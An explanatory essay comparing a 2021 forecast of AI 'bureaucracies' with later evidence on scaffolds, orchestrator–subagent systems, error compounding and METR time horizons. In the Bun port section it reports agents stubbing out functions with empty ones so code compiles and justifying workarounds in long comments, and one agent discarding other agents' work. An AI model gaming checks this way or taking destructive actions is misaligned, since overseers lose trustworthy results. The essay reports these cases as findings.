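1. The program starts with an archive of simple agents and their scores.

2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as a single function. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is really new.

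3. The program tests the new agent on a set of example tasks. If the code produces errors, the meta agent can try to fix it up to five times.

4. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive, and the cycle repeats.

This is close to the artificial evolution that Kokotajlo proposed in March 2021, except that a model reads the earlier designs and chooses what to try next. Both methods leave the models themselves unchanged.

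*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes several successors. AgentSquare and Archon search through combinations of ready-made modules. MAS-GPT and ScoreFlow train a model to write a new multi-agent system for each question, which moves the design work into the model's parameters.

An automated search also has to pay for itself. Suppose a search costs $600 and finds an agent that saves 3 cents per task. The user breaks even after 20,000 tasks. If a new model makes the design out of date after three months, the user has to run more than 200 tasks a day to recover the cost. A bank that processes thousands of forms a day could easily do so, but someone who occasionally uses an agent to buy a USB stick could not.

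By September 2026, a model could do some of this design work during the task. ARC Prize observed that Astra, working in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run its own code, wrote a different set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. Kokotajlo's March 2021 post had included models that write their own functions. Experts had a smaller role here than in the August forecast, because people supplied an environment for running code and the model worked out what to build.

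### Whether better models make scaffolds obsolete

One view is that any scaffold is a temporary fix for something current models can't do. Programmers add a planning step because the model plans badly, and when a later model plans well, the step only adds cost. On SWE-bench, the gap between scaffolds was 16 points with GPT-4o and 20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but less than one point between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands with Opus 4.5, which fits this view. Land expects the same to happen to his own system, and writes that models released after his submission had already narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost.

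The usual reply is that developers then move on to harder tasks, where a new scaffold helps again. Land makes a version of this argument, expecting his method to score higher with stronger models even as its lead shrinks. The SWE-bench scores may also exaggerate how far the gap has closed. Faulty tests limit even a very good system to about 84%, so two scaffolds that score around 77% have little room to differ.

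Starace's results only weakly support this reply. If the spoiled runs are left out, the choice of scaffold changed Opus 4.7's score by 3 points on the easier GAIA questions and 28 on the harder ones. The contrast disappears if those runs count as failures, which makes the gaps 13 and 14 points.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better example of a hard task where the strongest model still gained a lot from its scaffold. But Astra's gain came from memory, which a better model would still need, because a model can't use information that never reaches its input. Code that keeps the history, runs the tools and gets approval before spending money is therefore likely to last. Experts were supposed to keep improving the part of a bureaucracy that directs the model's thinking, but that code is much more likely to become obsolete.

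## Many agents working on one task

Groups of agents that delegate work and review the results resemble the "bureaucracies" of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast more closely than a single agent does. AI companies now sell such systems, and programmers have used them on some very large jobs. A group can read more material than a single agent can, and finish sooner. But its members can repeat one another's work, lose instructions when they pass tasks on, and make incompatible changes.

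### How an orchestrator works

Most of these systems put one agent in charge, called the orchestrator or lead agent. Suppose an office wants 500 USB-C sticks and asks such a system to find the best offer from 12 suppliers. The steps below follow the design in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025).

1. The orchestrator splits the task. It might plan to use three subagents with four suppliers each. It saves the plan outside its context window, so that the plan survives if the window fills up.

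2. It briefs each subagent. A good brief gives the goal, the format for the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. A subagent starts with an empty history, so it can't know that the sticks have to be USB-C unless the brief includes this.

3. The subagents work at the same time, each in its own context window. They open pages, judge what they find and search again if something is missing.

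4. The orchestrator merges the results. It receives three short lists of prices and can start more subagents if it needs to.

5. Another agent checks the result. In Anthropic's system, it matches each claim in the final report to a source.

Splitting the work saves time and reduces how much text each agent has to handle. If each supplier's pages take up 20,000 tokens, a single agent has to handle 240,000, while each subagent handles 80,000 and the orchestrator only a few hundred. A checker that took no part in the search can also catch a mistake that the orchestrator made early and then built on.

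On the other hand, each subagent has to read its own instructions, and several may open the same page. The orchestrator receives only what the subagents report, so if a subagent reports a supplier's price but not its minimum order of 1,000, the orchestrator can't take the minimum into account. And if the subagents can also buy things, two of them might each order 500 sticks.

### Searching with many agents

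Anthropic found that a group of agents, in which Claude Opus 4 directed subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test of research questions. The gain is relative, so a rise from 40% to 76%, for example, would count as 90%. One task was to list the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

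Anthropic reports that its agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The company thinks these extra tokens are the main reason groups do better. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. This is only a correlation, and a single agent might struggle to use four times as many tokens because its context window is limited. Still, it is unclear how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing the work and how much from doing more of it.

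Early versions of the system organised the work badly. The orchestrator sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it told three subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and the other two both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic fixed such problems mainly by rewriting prompts. It told the orchestrator to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison and more than ten for complex research. People therefore still supplied much of the organisation, as in Kokotajlo's bureaucracies, but the model decided how to apply it.

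More structure didn't always help. Anthropic tried grading research reports with several AI judges, each covering a different aspect, but a single call with one prompt produced grades that were more consistent and agreed better with people's judgments.

### Training the orchestrator

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to train its model to organise subagents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can choose to start a subagent, just as it can choose to search the web. The subagents run fixed, earlier copies of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other tool output. Moonshot says it trains only the orchestrator because training all the agents at once is unstable, and because it's hard to tell which agent was responsible when the final answer is wrong.

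The reward for a run is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The r_parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because otherwise it tends to settle into doing all the work itself. This creates an incentive to start unnecessary subagents, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on r_perf.

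Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps", which measure how long a run takes when some of the work happens at the same time:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

For each stage *t*, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose checking a supplier takes three steps. A single agent needs 36 steps to check 12 suppliers and one more to answer, for a total of 37. If three subagents check four suppliers each, the orchestrator takes one step to delegate, the subagents take 12 steps each in parallel, and the answer takes one more, for a total of 14. If one subagent gets ten suppliers and the others get one each, the total is 32, close to the single agent's 37. The agents take 36 steps to check the suppliers in every case, so the formula measures how long the task takes but not how much work the agents do in total.

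On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, the trained group scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for a single agent. The group also reached the same score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, the group scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. But a single agent scored 74.9% on BrowseComp when its program cleared out old history to make room. Managing the history therefore accounts for about 14 points of the group's 18-point lead, and using a group adds about 3.5.

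This is the closest known match to Kokotajlo's prediction that developers would train whole bureaucracies by RL, although here only the agent in charge learns. The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other company that had publicly said it trains its orchestrator by RL, but others may do so without disclosing it.

Researchers have also tried it with much smaller models. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to direct models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning used 3,742 mathematics problems. The researchers left out problems that a larger model always solved, because these teach almost nothing, and problems it never solved, because these might be faulty.

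*SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the orchestrator avoided repeated work and needless waiting.

### Why code is harder to divide

The day before Anthropic described its research system, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published nearly the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that goes up and down. The first makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the orchestrator has to combine them.

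Giving both subagents the original request would prevent some of these mistakes, but the bird and the background might still be in different styles, because neither subagent can see the other's work. Yan argues more generally that every action involves unstated decisions. In the earlier shopping example, one subagent might write the `cheapest` function to return None when nothing is in stock. Another might write the page that uses this function and expect an error instead. The page would then break, even though each piece looks fine by itself.

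Yan recommended a single agent, with a second model to summarise its history on very long jobs. He pointed out that the subagents in Claude Code only answered questions at that time and didn't write code. Anthropic largely agreed about programming. It considered most coding tasks harder to divide than research and said agents weren't yet good at coordinating with one another in real time.

Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) partly changed his mind. Cognition still saw little use of systems in which several agents write code at once, but it had deployed systems in which one agent writes and others advise it. An agent called Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. Yan doesn't say how often the reviewer reports a bug that isn't there.

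In 2025 he had told developers to share as much context as possible between agents, yet the reviewer worked best when it shared none with the coding agent. He attributes this to models making worse decisions as their histories grow. After hours of work, the coding agent's history is full of commands and abandoned ideas, while the reviewer starts with only the changed code. The coding agent has the user's instructions, so it then decides which of the reviewer's comments to act on.

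### The Bun port

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had dozens of agents write code at the same time, which Yan had advised against. Sumner is the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He had chosen to write Bun in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to manage much of the memory by hand, and mistakes in doing this had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust, a different language, detects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

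He first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. After that he ran about 50 workflows. In most of them, one agent wrote or fixed a piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers received the changed code but none of the first agent's reasoning. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once on four copies of the project.

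The first complete draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked. Sumner had the agents turn about 16,000 compiler errors into a list of jobs, and later did the same with failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. He merged the new code on 14 May, after the whole test suite passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

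Agents began to interfere with one another within the first two minutes of the full translation. One ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in a project, including those of the other agents. Sumner banned such commands. Later, agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within hours.

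The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, more than 100 times as many. Most of what they read was text the program had already sent in earlier calls. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year for the port.

He also lists 19 new bugs, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked the same in both languages. The line checked a value and added a file to a list, but Rust leaves such checks out of released versions of a program, so the file was never added.

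Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a version of Claude that the company hadn't yet released. His estimate for human engineers is only a guess. But outsiders can confirm that the new code is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found 563 Rust file names in the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

Yan's objection applies much less to this job than to most programming. The old code had already settled nearly every decision that two agents might have made differently. More than a million automatic checks could test whether the new program behaved like the old one. The checks worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. Yan makes the same point about other large demonstrations, such as groups of agents that built a web browser and a C compiler. Those projects had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

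The port is also one of the best examples of a bureaucracy on the strict reading. A person designed the roles and their order, and both were fixed, except that Sumner described the workflows in words and Claude wrote the code for them. At the peak rate, 64 agents could do up to 704 agent-days of work in 11 days, so one agent might have needed nearly two years. The structure clearly saved time, but nobody had a single agent do the same job for comparison, so it's unknown how much the structure improved the code.

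### Comparisons with a single agent

Studies of multi-agent systems in general provide less favourable evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) summarises the best-known study, in which Cemri and colleagues analysed more than 1,600 records of runs by seven popular systems. They found 14 types of failure in three groups: poor design, such as unclear instructions and roles; breakdowns between agents; and weak checking of results. They traced 79% of the failures to unclear instructions and poor coordination rather than to the limits of the models.

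Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that such systems fail between 41% and 87% of the time "in production". That phrase is probably misleading, because they describe the runs as coding, mathematics and general-purpose tasks, which sound more like tests than work for customers. The rates also don't measure how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that a single agent with the same tools and documents often did as well as a group or better, at a much lower cost. Ao and colleagues explain why earlier studies could have missed this. A group usually makes more searches and reads more text than the single agent it is compared with, so it may do better because it has more information. Anthropic's 90.2% result is open to this objection.

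Nechepurenko and Shuvalov organised copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in five different ways and had them forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Every design used the same model and tools, and no agent could search the web. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no two designs differed in accuracy by a statistically significant amount. A sample of 100 questions is too small to rule out moderate differences, but the result suggests that the choice of structure matters little when every agent has the same information and there is no work to divide among them.

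The evidence for using groups of agents mostly comes from different kinds of task than the evidence against it. Groups do best when the material is too much for one context window and falls into separate parts, as when finding the board members of many companies. Subagents might likewise help an office that wants prices from 12 suppliers. Groups can also write code in parallel if something outside the group, such as the old version of Bun, has already settled how the pieces should fit together. For a new program, one writer with a separate reviewer seems safer. For a single question that fits easily into one context window, extra agents mainly add cost, so they probably wouldn't benefit a person who wants one USB stick.

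### Agents that agree too soon

In some multi-agent systems, no agent is in charge. The agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 of these debates that ended with a wrong answer. The questions covered subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming.

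Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% included at least one error, and reasoning errors were as common in successful debates as in failed ones. Failed debates differed in what followed the errors. The agents stuck to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones, and agreed too early in 71%, compared with 20%.

Agents that had made different mistakes often began to agree on one of them after first exchanging answers. In groups that were mostly wrong, agents with the right answer abandoned it more than twice as often as they persuaded the others.

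Debate still seems to have helped on balance. When most of the agents started with a wrong answer, the group ended up right about a third of the time, and when most started right, it ended up wrong only 9% of the time. These figures imply that debate raised the share of correct groups from about 39% to 56%. But on ethics questions, it lowered the share from 70.5% to 61.5%.

Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the system at a time. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and giving agents different roles had no detectable effect. Putting one agent in charge made answers less likely to switch back and forth but no more likely to be right.

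### How far the comparison with an office goes

Many of these failures also occur in offices, where managers give vague instructions, two people do the same work, and a meeting agrees on the first plausible idea. Yan found that a Devin managing other Devins gave overly detailed orders about code it hadn't read and acted as if the others had information that only it had received. The Devins it managed didn't pass on discoveries that would have changed their colleagues' work. When Moonshot rewarded its orchestrator for starting subagents, it had to guard against the orchestrator starting unnecessary ones to earn the reward, as a manager might hire unneeded staff if their pay depended on the size of the department.

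The comparison to an office is weaker on the reasons for dividing work. A company has separate lawyers and accountants because few people are good at both jobs. Copies of one model all have the same knowledge, so calling one the planner and another the critic adds no expertise. This may be why roles made no difference in the debates. Dividing a job does leave each copy more room in its context window, so it makes more sense to split the documents among the copies than to assign them different professions.

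Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. Pitre and colleagues found that groups built from a single model communicated better than mixed groups but were worse at recovering from mistakes. Yan reports that Cognition did better on its hardest problems by having Claude and GPT models consult each other.

Sumner and Yan both use separate reviewers, but they disagree about why this works. Sumner thinks the Claude that wrote the code wants it accepted, as a human programmer would. Yan thinks agents have no egos and the reviewer does better because its history is short. An experiment could help decide between them. If Yan is right, a new agent given only the code should find more bugs than the original agent, even if nobody tells it to be critical, and its advantage should grow with the length of the original agent's history.

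### Better models or better organisation

Kokotajlo's fourth premise was that bigger models and training would fix the problems of early systems. Cemri and colleagues concluded instead that most failures of multi-agent systems call for better organisation. Their figure of 79% is weaker support for this than it looks, because sorting failures by type can't show what would have prevented them. An unclear brief, for example, counts as a failure of organisation, but a better model might write a clearer brief, or notice that the one it received was unclear and ask about it.

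Cognition's experience gives the premise some support. Yan predicted in 2025 that agents would learn to work together as a side effect of getting better at communicating with people. By 2026 he thought models had become much better at summarising what a collaborator needs to know. In one experiment, Cognition had a small, fast model called SWE-1.5 ask a stronger model for help when it got stuck. This didn't work well because SWE-1.5 was bad at recognising when it needed help. It worked better with SWE-1.5's successor, and well when both models were among the strongest available.

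But the problems with Devins managing other Devins did not go away on their own. Yan blames them on training, since models had never practised tasks that required passing messages to one another. This explanation fits the premise's claim about training better than its claim about bigger models.

The debate study is harder to interpret. Its agents agreed too early, misread the question and ignored corrections about as often with one model as with another. This may not count against the premise, because all the models were openly available and had between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, well below the best of 2026. Reorganising the groups didn't fix these failures either.

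Some problems would remain even with a perfect model. Two subagents that can't see each other's work can't reliably make the same arbitrary choice, so they need a shared rule, or only one of them can be allowed to write. People don't have to supply this organisation themselves. Kokotajlo expected specialists to find better bureaucracy designs by trial and error, but in Kimi K2.5 the orchestrator learns to divide the work this way during RL.

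## Why long runs fail and how dependable agents have become

In his entry for 2024, Kokotajlo predicted that agents would get "distracted" and wander off course, and that developers would get impressive results from them but be unable to make them do most tasks "OK all the time". Later experiments support his explanation of the wandering and suggest that newer models wander less. His second prediction has held up for longer. At the end of 2025, one of the best models available could do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take about half an hour.

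### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing a 100-step job is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
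| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use this calculation to argue that businesses shouldn't rely on single runs of a model, however good it is. They work for Lyzr, a company with its own remedy to offer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is

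n = ln s / ln p

For s = 50%, a success rate of 99% per step gives 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean that an agent can handle jobs ten times as long. The "illusion" in the title is that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that one failure doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The main objection is that agents can repair mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

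Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR researchers read the records of 31 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-4 and 32 by a newer one. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the newer agent was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed, as AutoGPT often did. But both agents did worse without clear feedback, or when they had to look for the information they needed.

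Feedback matters because an agent can't repair a mistake that it doesn't notice. A coding agent that breaks a function usually gets an error message, but a shopping agent that orders a USB stick with the wrong plug gets an order confirmation and has already spent the money. The compounding formula therefore overstates how often agents fail at programming with good tests, and is more accurate for jobs in which mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone.

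### Why agents wander

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the chance of a mistake stays the same during a run. They wanted a task so simple that mistakes couldn't come from poor planning or missing knowledge. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69. The models were almost perfect at looking up a number or adding two numbers when they did nothing else, so the hard part was keeping track of the total over many turns.

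Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its own previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy may have fallen because the history grew longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely.

To separate these explanations, the researchers gave models an altered record of earlier turns, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as that share rose, which length alone would not explain. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the way models learn to predict text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

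Larger models handled long histories much better. When the history contained no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But they still got worse when the history contained wrong answers, so size alone didn't fix self-conditioning. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering didn't get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This supports Kokotajlo's diagnosis that an agent's own stream of text can lead it astray, and his view that training would help. But training may not fully explain the reasoning models' results, because the program removed their old reasoning from the history, so each turn started fairly fresh. Ordinary models also improved when the program kept only the most recent turns. Dropping earlier turns works for a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but it would have made an agent forget that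 the user wanted a USB-C plug.

Prompting models to check their own work was less successful. Some models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner. The reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

The researchers then asked how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the error rate was constant, Claude Sonnet 4 made about one mistake in 1,900 steps and GPT-5 about one in 9,800. At those rates, both would score above 99.9% on a test of single additions.

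Keeping a running total is very different from carrying out practical tasks, so Sinha and colleagues also looked through other researchers' notes on failed runs in more realistic tests. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on the household chores of ALFWorld. These figures are rough because the researchers counted runs in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because the same obstacle is still in its way.

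### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (2025) shows how far an agent can stray from its task when it has to keep a simulated vending machine stocked over many days. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the trouble began with a small mistake about dates. The agent believed its orders had arrived before they had, and told a subagent to restock the machine with goods that weren't there yet.

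The agent treated the failed restocking as a breakdown of the whole system, when a person would probably have waited a day and tried again. It searched the web for a support team that didn't exist and sent urgent emails to an imaginary group of executives. By message 245 of 1,076, it had announced that the business was closed. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging fees, so the agent sent another email reporting the fees as unauthorised.

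This run closely matches Kokotajlo's picture of a stream of text that wanders "into some silly direction", but it never reached the gibberish he also predicted. Each email was well written and made sense if the previous ones were true. That made the failure harder to catch automatically than gibberish, because a program that checked only the latest message would have found nothing obviously wrong.

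The run comes from the bad end of one model's results, so it shows what can happen and not how often. Later tests use longer or larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) describes several of them:

- Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, and its Arena version has several agents compete with one machine each.
- RetailBench puts an agent in charge of a supermarket.
- Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each simulate an online shop.
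- E-Commerce Bench has up to four online shops that share a warehouse.

AutoVend covers vending machines at several sites and examines how performance changes over time and with the size of the business. Most earlier tests of agents ended with a single purchase or conversation. AutoVend can reveal mistakes that take weeks to do damage, such as buying so much stock in March that the business runs out of cash in May.

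The usual score is the money an agent has made by the end of a run. But an agent that traded steadily can finish with the same balance as one that made large profits early and then stopped restocking, and a low balance can result from either losing track of the task or setting poor prices. Newer tests therefore also measure progress along the way, or try to trace gains and losses to particular decisions.

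### A million steps without an error

If errors add up, one remedy is to catch each one before the next step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

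The researchers used a small model without special reasoning training, GPT-4.1 mini:

1. The program asks for one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.

2. It throws away suspicious replies. These are replies in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. The model made a mistake in about one in ten of its long replies, compared with about one in 1,000 of the shorter ones.

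3. It repeats the question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. That answer becomes the starting position for the next step.

The voting makes an enormous difference. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its mistakes go to the same wrong answer, the right one gets ahead by d votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

With p = 99.9% and d = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run over a million steps. The actual run contained no mistakes. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be 0.999^1,048,575, which is effectively zero.

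The required lead also grows slowly as the job gets longer, so a job with twice as many steps costs only a little more than twice as much. The cost stays low only if each call handles few steps. If a call handled 5,000 moves at 99.9% accuracy per move, more than 99% of replies would contain a mistake. Two replies would rarely agree on every move, so the program would have to ask many more times before one answer gained the required lead.

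Meyerson and colleagues had to solve several problems before the run began. They gave the model a strategy that always works for an even number of disks, so it never had to plan, and they knew what counted as a step. Each step had one right answer, so ordinary code could count the votes, and a few lines of text described everything the next call needed. The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the same puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model could carry out a known plan, and they name how to find suitable steps in other tasks as the central open question.

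Few tasks divide this way. Three calls to design a professor's website will produce three different websites, none of them simply wrong. A shopping agent can call the model three times to choose which stick to buy, but it can't place three orders and keep the most common one. If the request doesn't mention the plug, all three answers may be the same unsuitable stick.

Shared mistakes are the main weakness of voting. Patel and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five models reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.11% if the models make mistakes independently. But if all five misunderstand the same 1% of requests, no number of votes can bring the error rate below 1%. Even in the Towers of Hanoi, where two trials of 10,000 steps had no errors at the same step, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

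Voting also helped very little when Sinha and colleagues had models keep running totals. One likely reason is that every vote came from a model with the same history, including its earlier mistakes. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, each call received only the latest position, so an unusual reply could affect later steps only if it won the vote.

The million-step system shows that code around a weak model can make it extremely reliable, which is a point in favour of Kokotajlo's bureaucracies. The system falls just outside the strict reading of his prediction because every call used the same prompt. The researchers also built an early version that used different prompts to split a problem, choose between splits, solve the parts and judge the solutions. They call its results on multiplying large numbers promising.

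### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An impressive demonstration needs only one good run, but a dependable assistant must succeed on nearly every run. Researchers measure dependability with pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. Someone who publishes the best of four recorded attempts is in effect showing pass@4. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%.

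An agent's pass^k on a set of tasks depends on how its successes are spread across them. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One has a 50% chance on every task, so its pass^4 is 6%. The other always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^4 is 50%. The second agent is much more useful if its user can tell which tasks it can do.

Real agents are somewhere in between. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian about METR's tests, in which each model attempts the same task several times. In 83% of cases, all the attempts had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So an agent succeeds every time on many tasks and would keep failing on many others however often the user retried, which means that most of its failures aren't due to bad luck.

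METR summarises such tests as time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. The 80% horizon is the length it is expected to complete four times out of five. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may finish or fail a two-hour task within minutes.

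According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR gets these figures by running a model about eight times on each task and measuring how long people take. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of the human time, and finds the human time at which the predicted rate is 50% or 80%.

In 2025, METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both doubled about every seven months, so agents' dependability was improving about as fast as their capability. METR didn't have enough data to measure horizons at 95% or above with any confidence, though many jobs need that level of reliability.

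### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. If so, its success rate falls like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon T is its half-life:

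success rate after t minutes = 2^(−t/T)

This is the same compounding formula, with minutes instead of steps, so an agent that can do a day's work half the time has only a 25% chance of getting two days' work right.

The formula makes a prediction that anyone can check. To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8:

t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 T

METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close to METR's figure of 15 given how noisy the data are. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on its original set of tasks. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27, less than a third of the prediction.

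By then the theory had other problems. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew it after another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate after t minutes = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1. If κ is lower, the success rate falls steeply at first and then flattens, as if the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has run without failing. Every model had a κ below 1, and most were near 0.6. Humans had a κ of about 0.37, so their success rate fell even more slowly on very long tasks. With κ at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, still well above 27 minutes. Ord was puzzled by the gap and thought noise might explain part of it.

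The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is not enough to show that agents make most of their mistakes early and then become more reliable, because it can also appear when some tasks are much harder for an agent than their length suggests. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, with a half-life of 1,100 minutes on 60% of tasks and 29 minutes on the other 40%. At 27 minutes, it succeeds on nearly all of the easier tasks and just over half of the harder ones, for a total of 80%. Its overall success rate falls to 50% at about 290 minutes. These horizons are almost exactly those of Opus 4.5, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

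Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves that it applies much more widely. Whenever a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, either a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or a failure rate that rises during each task can explain the curve.

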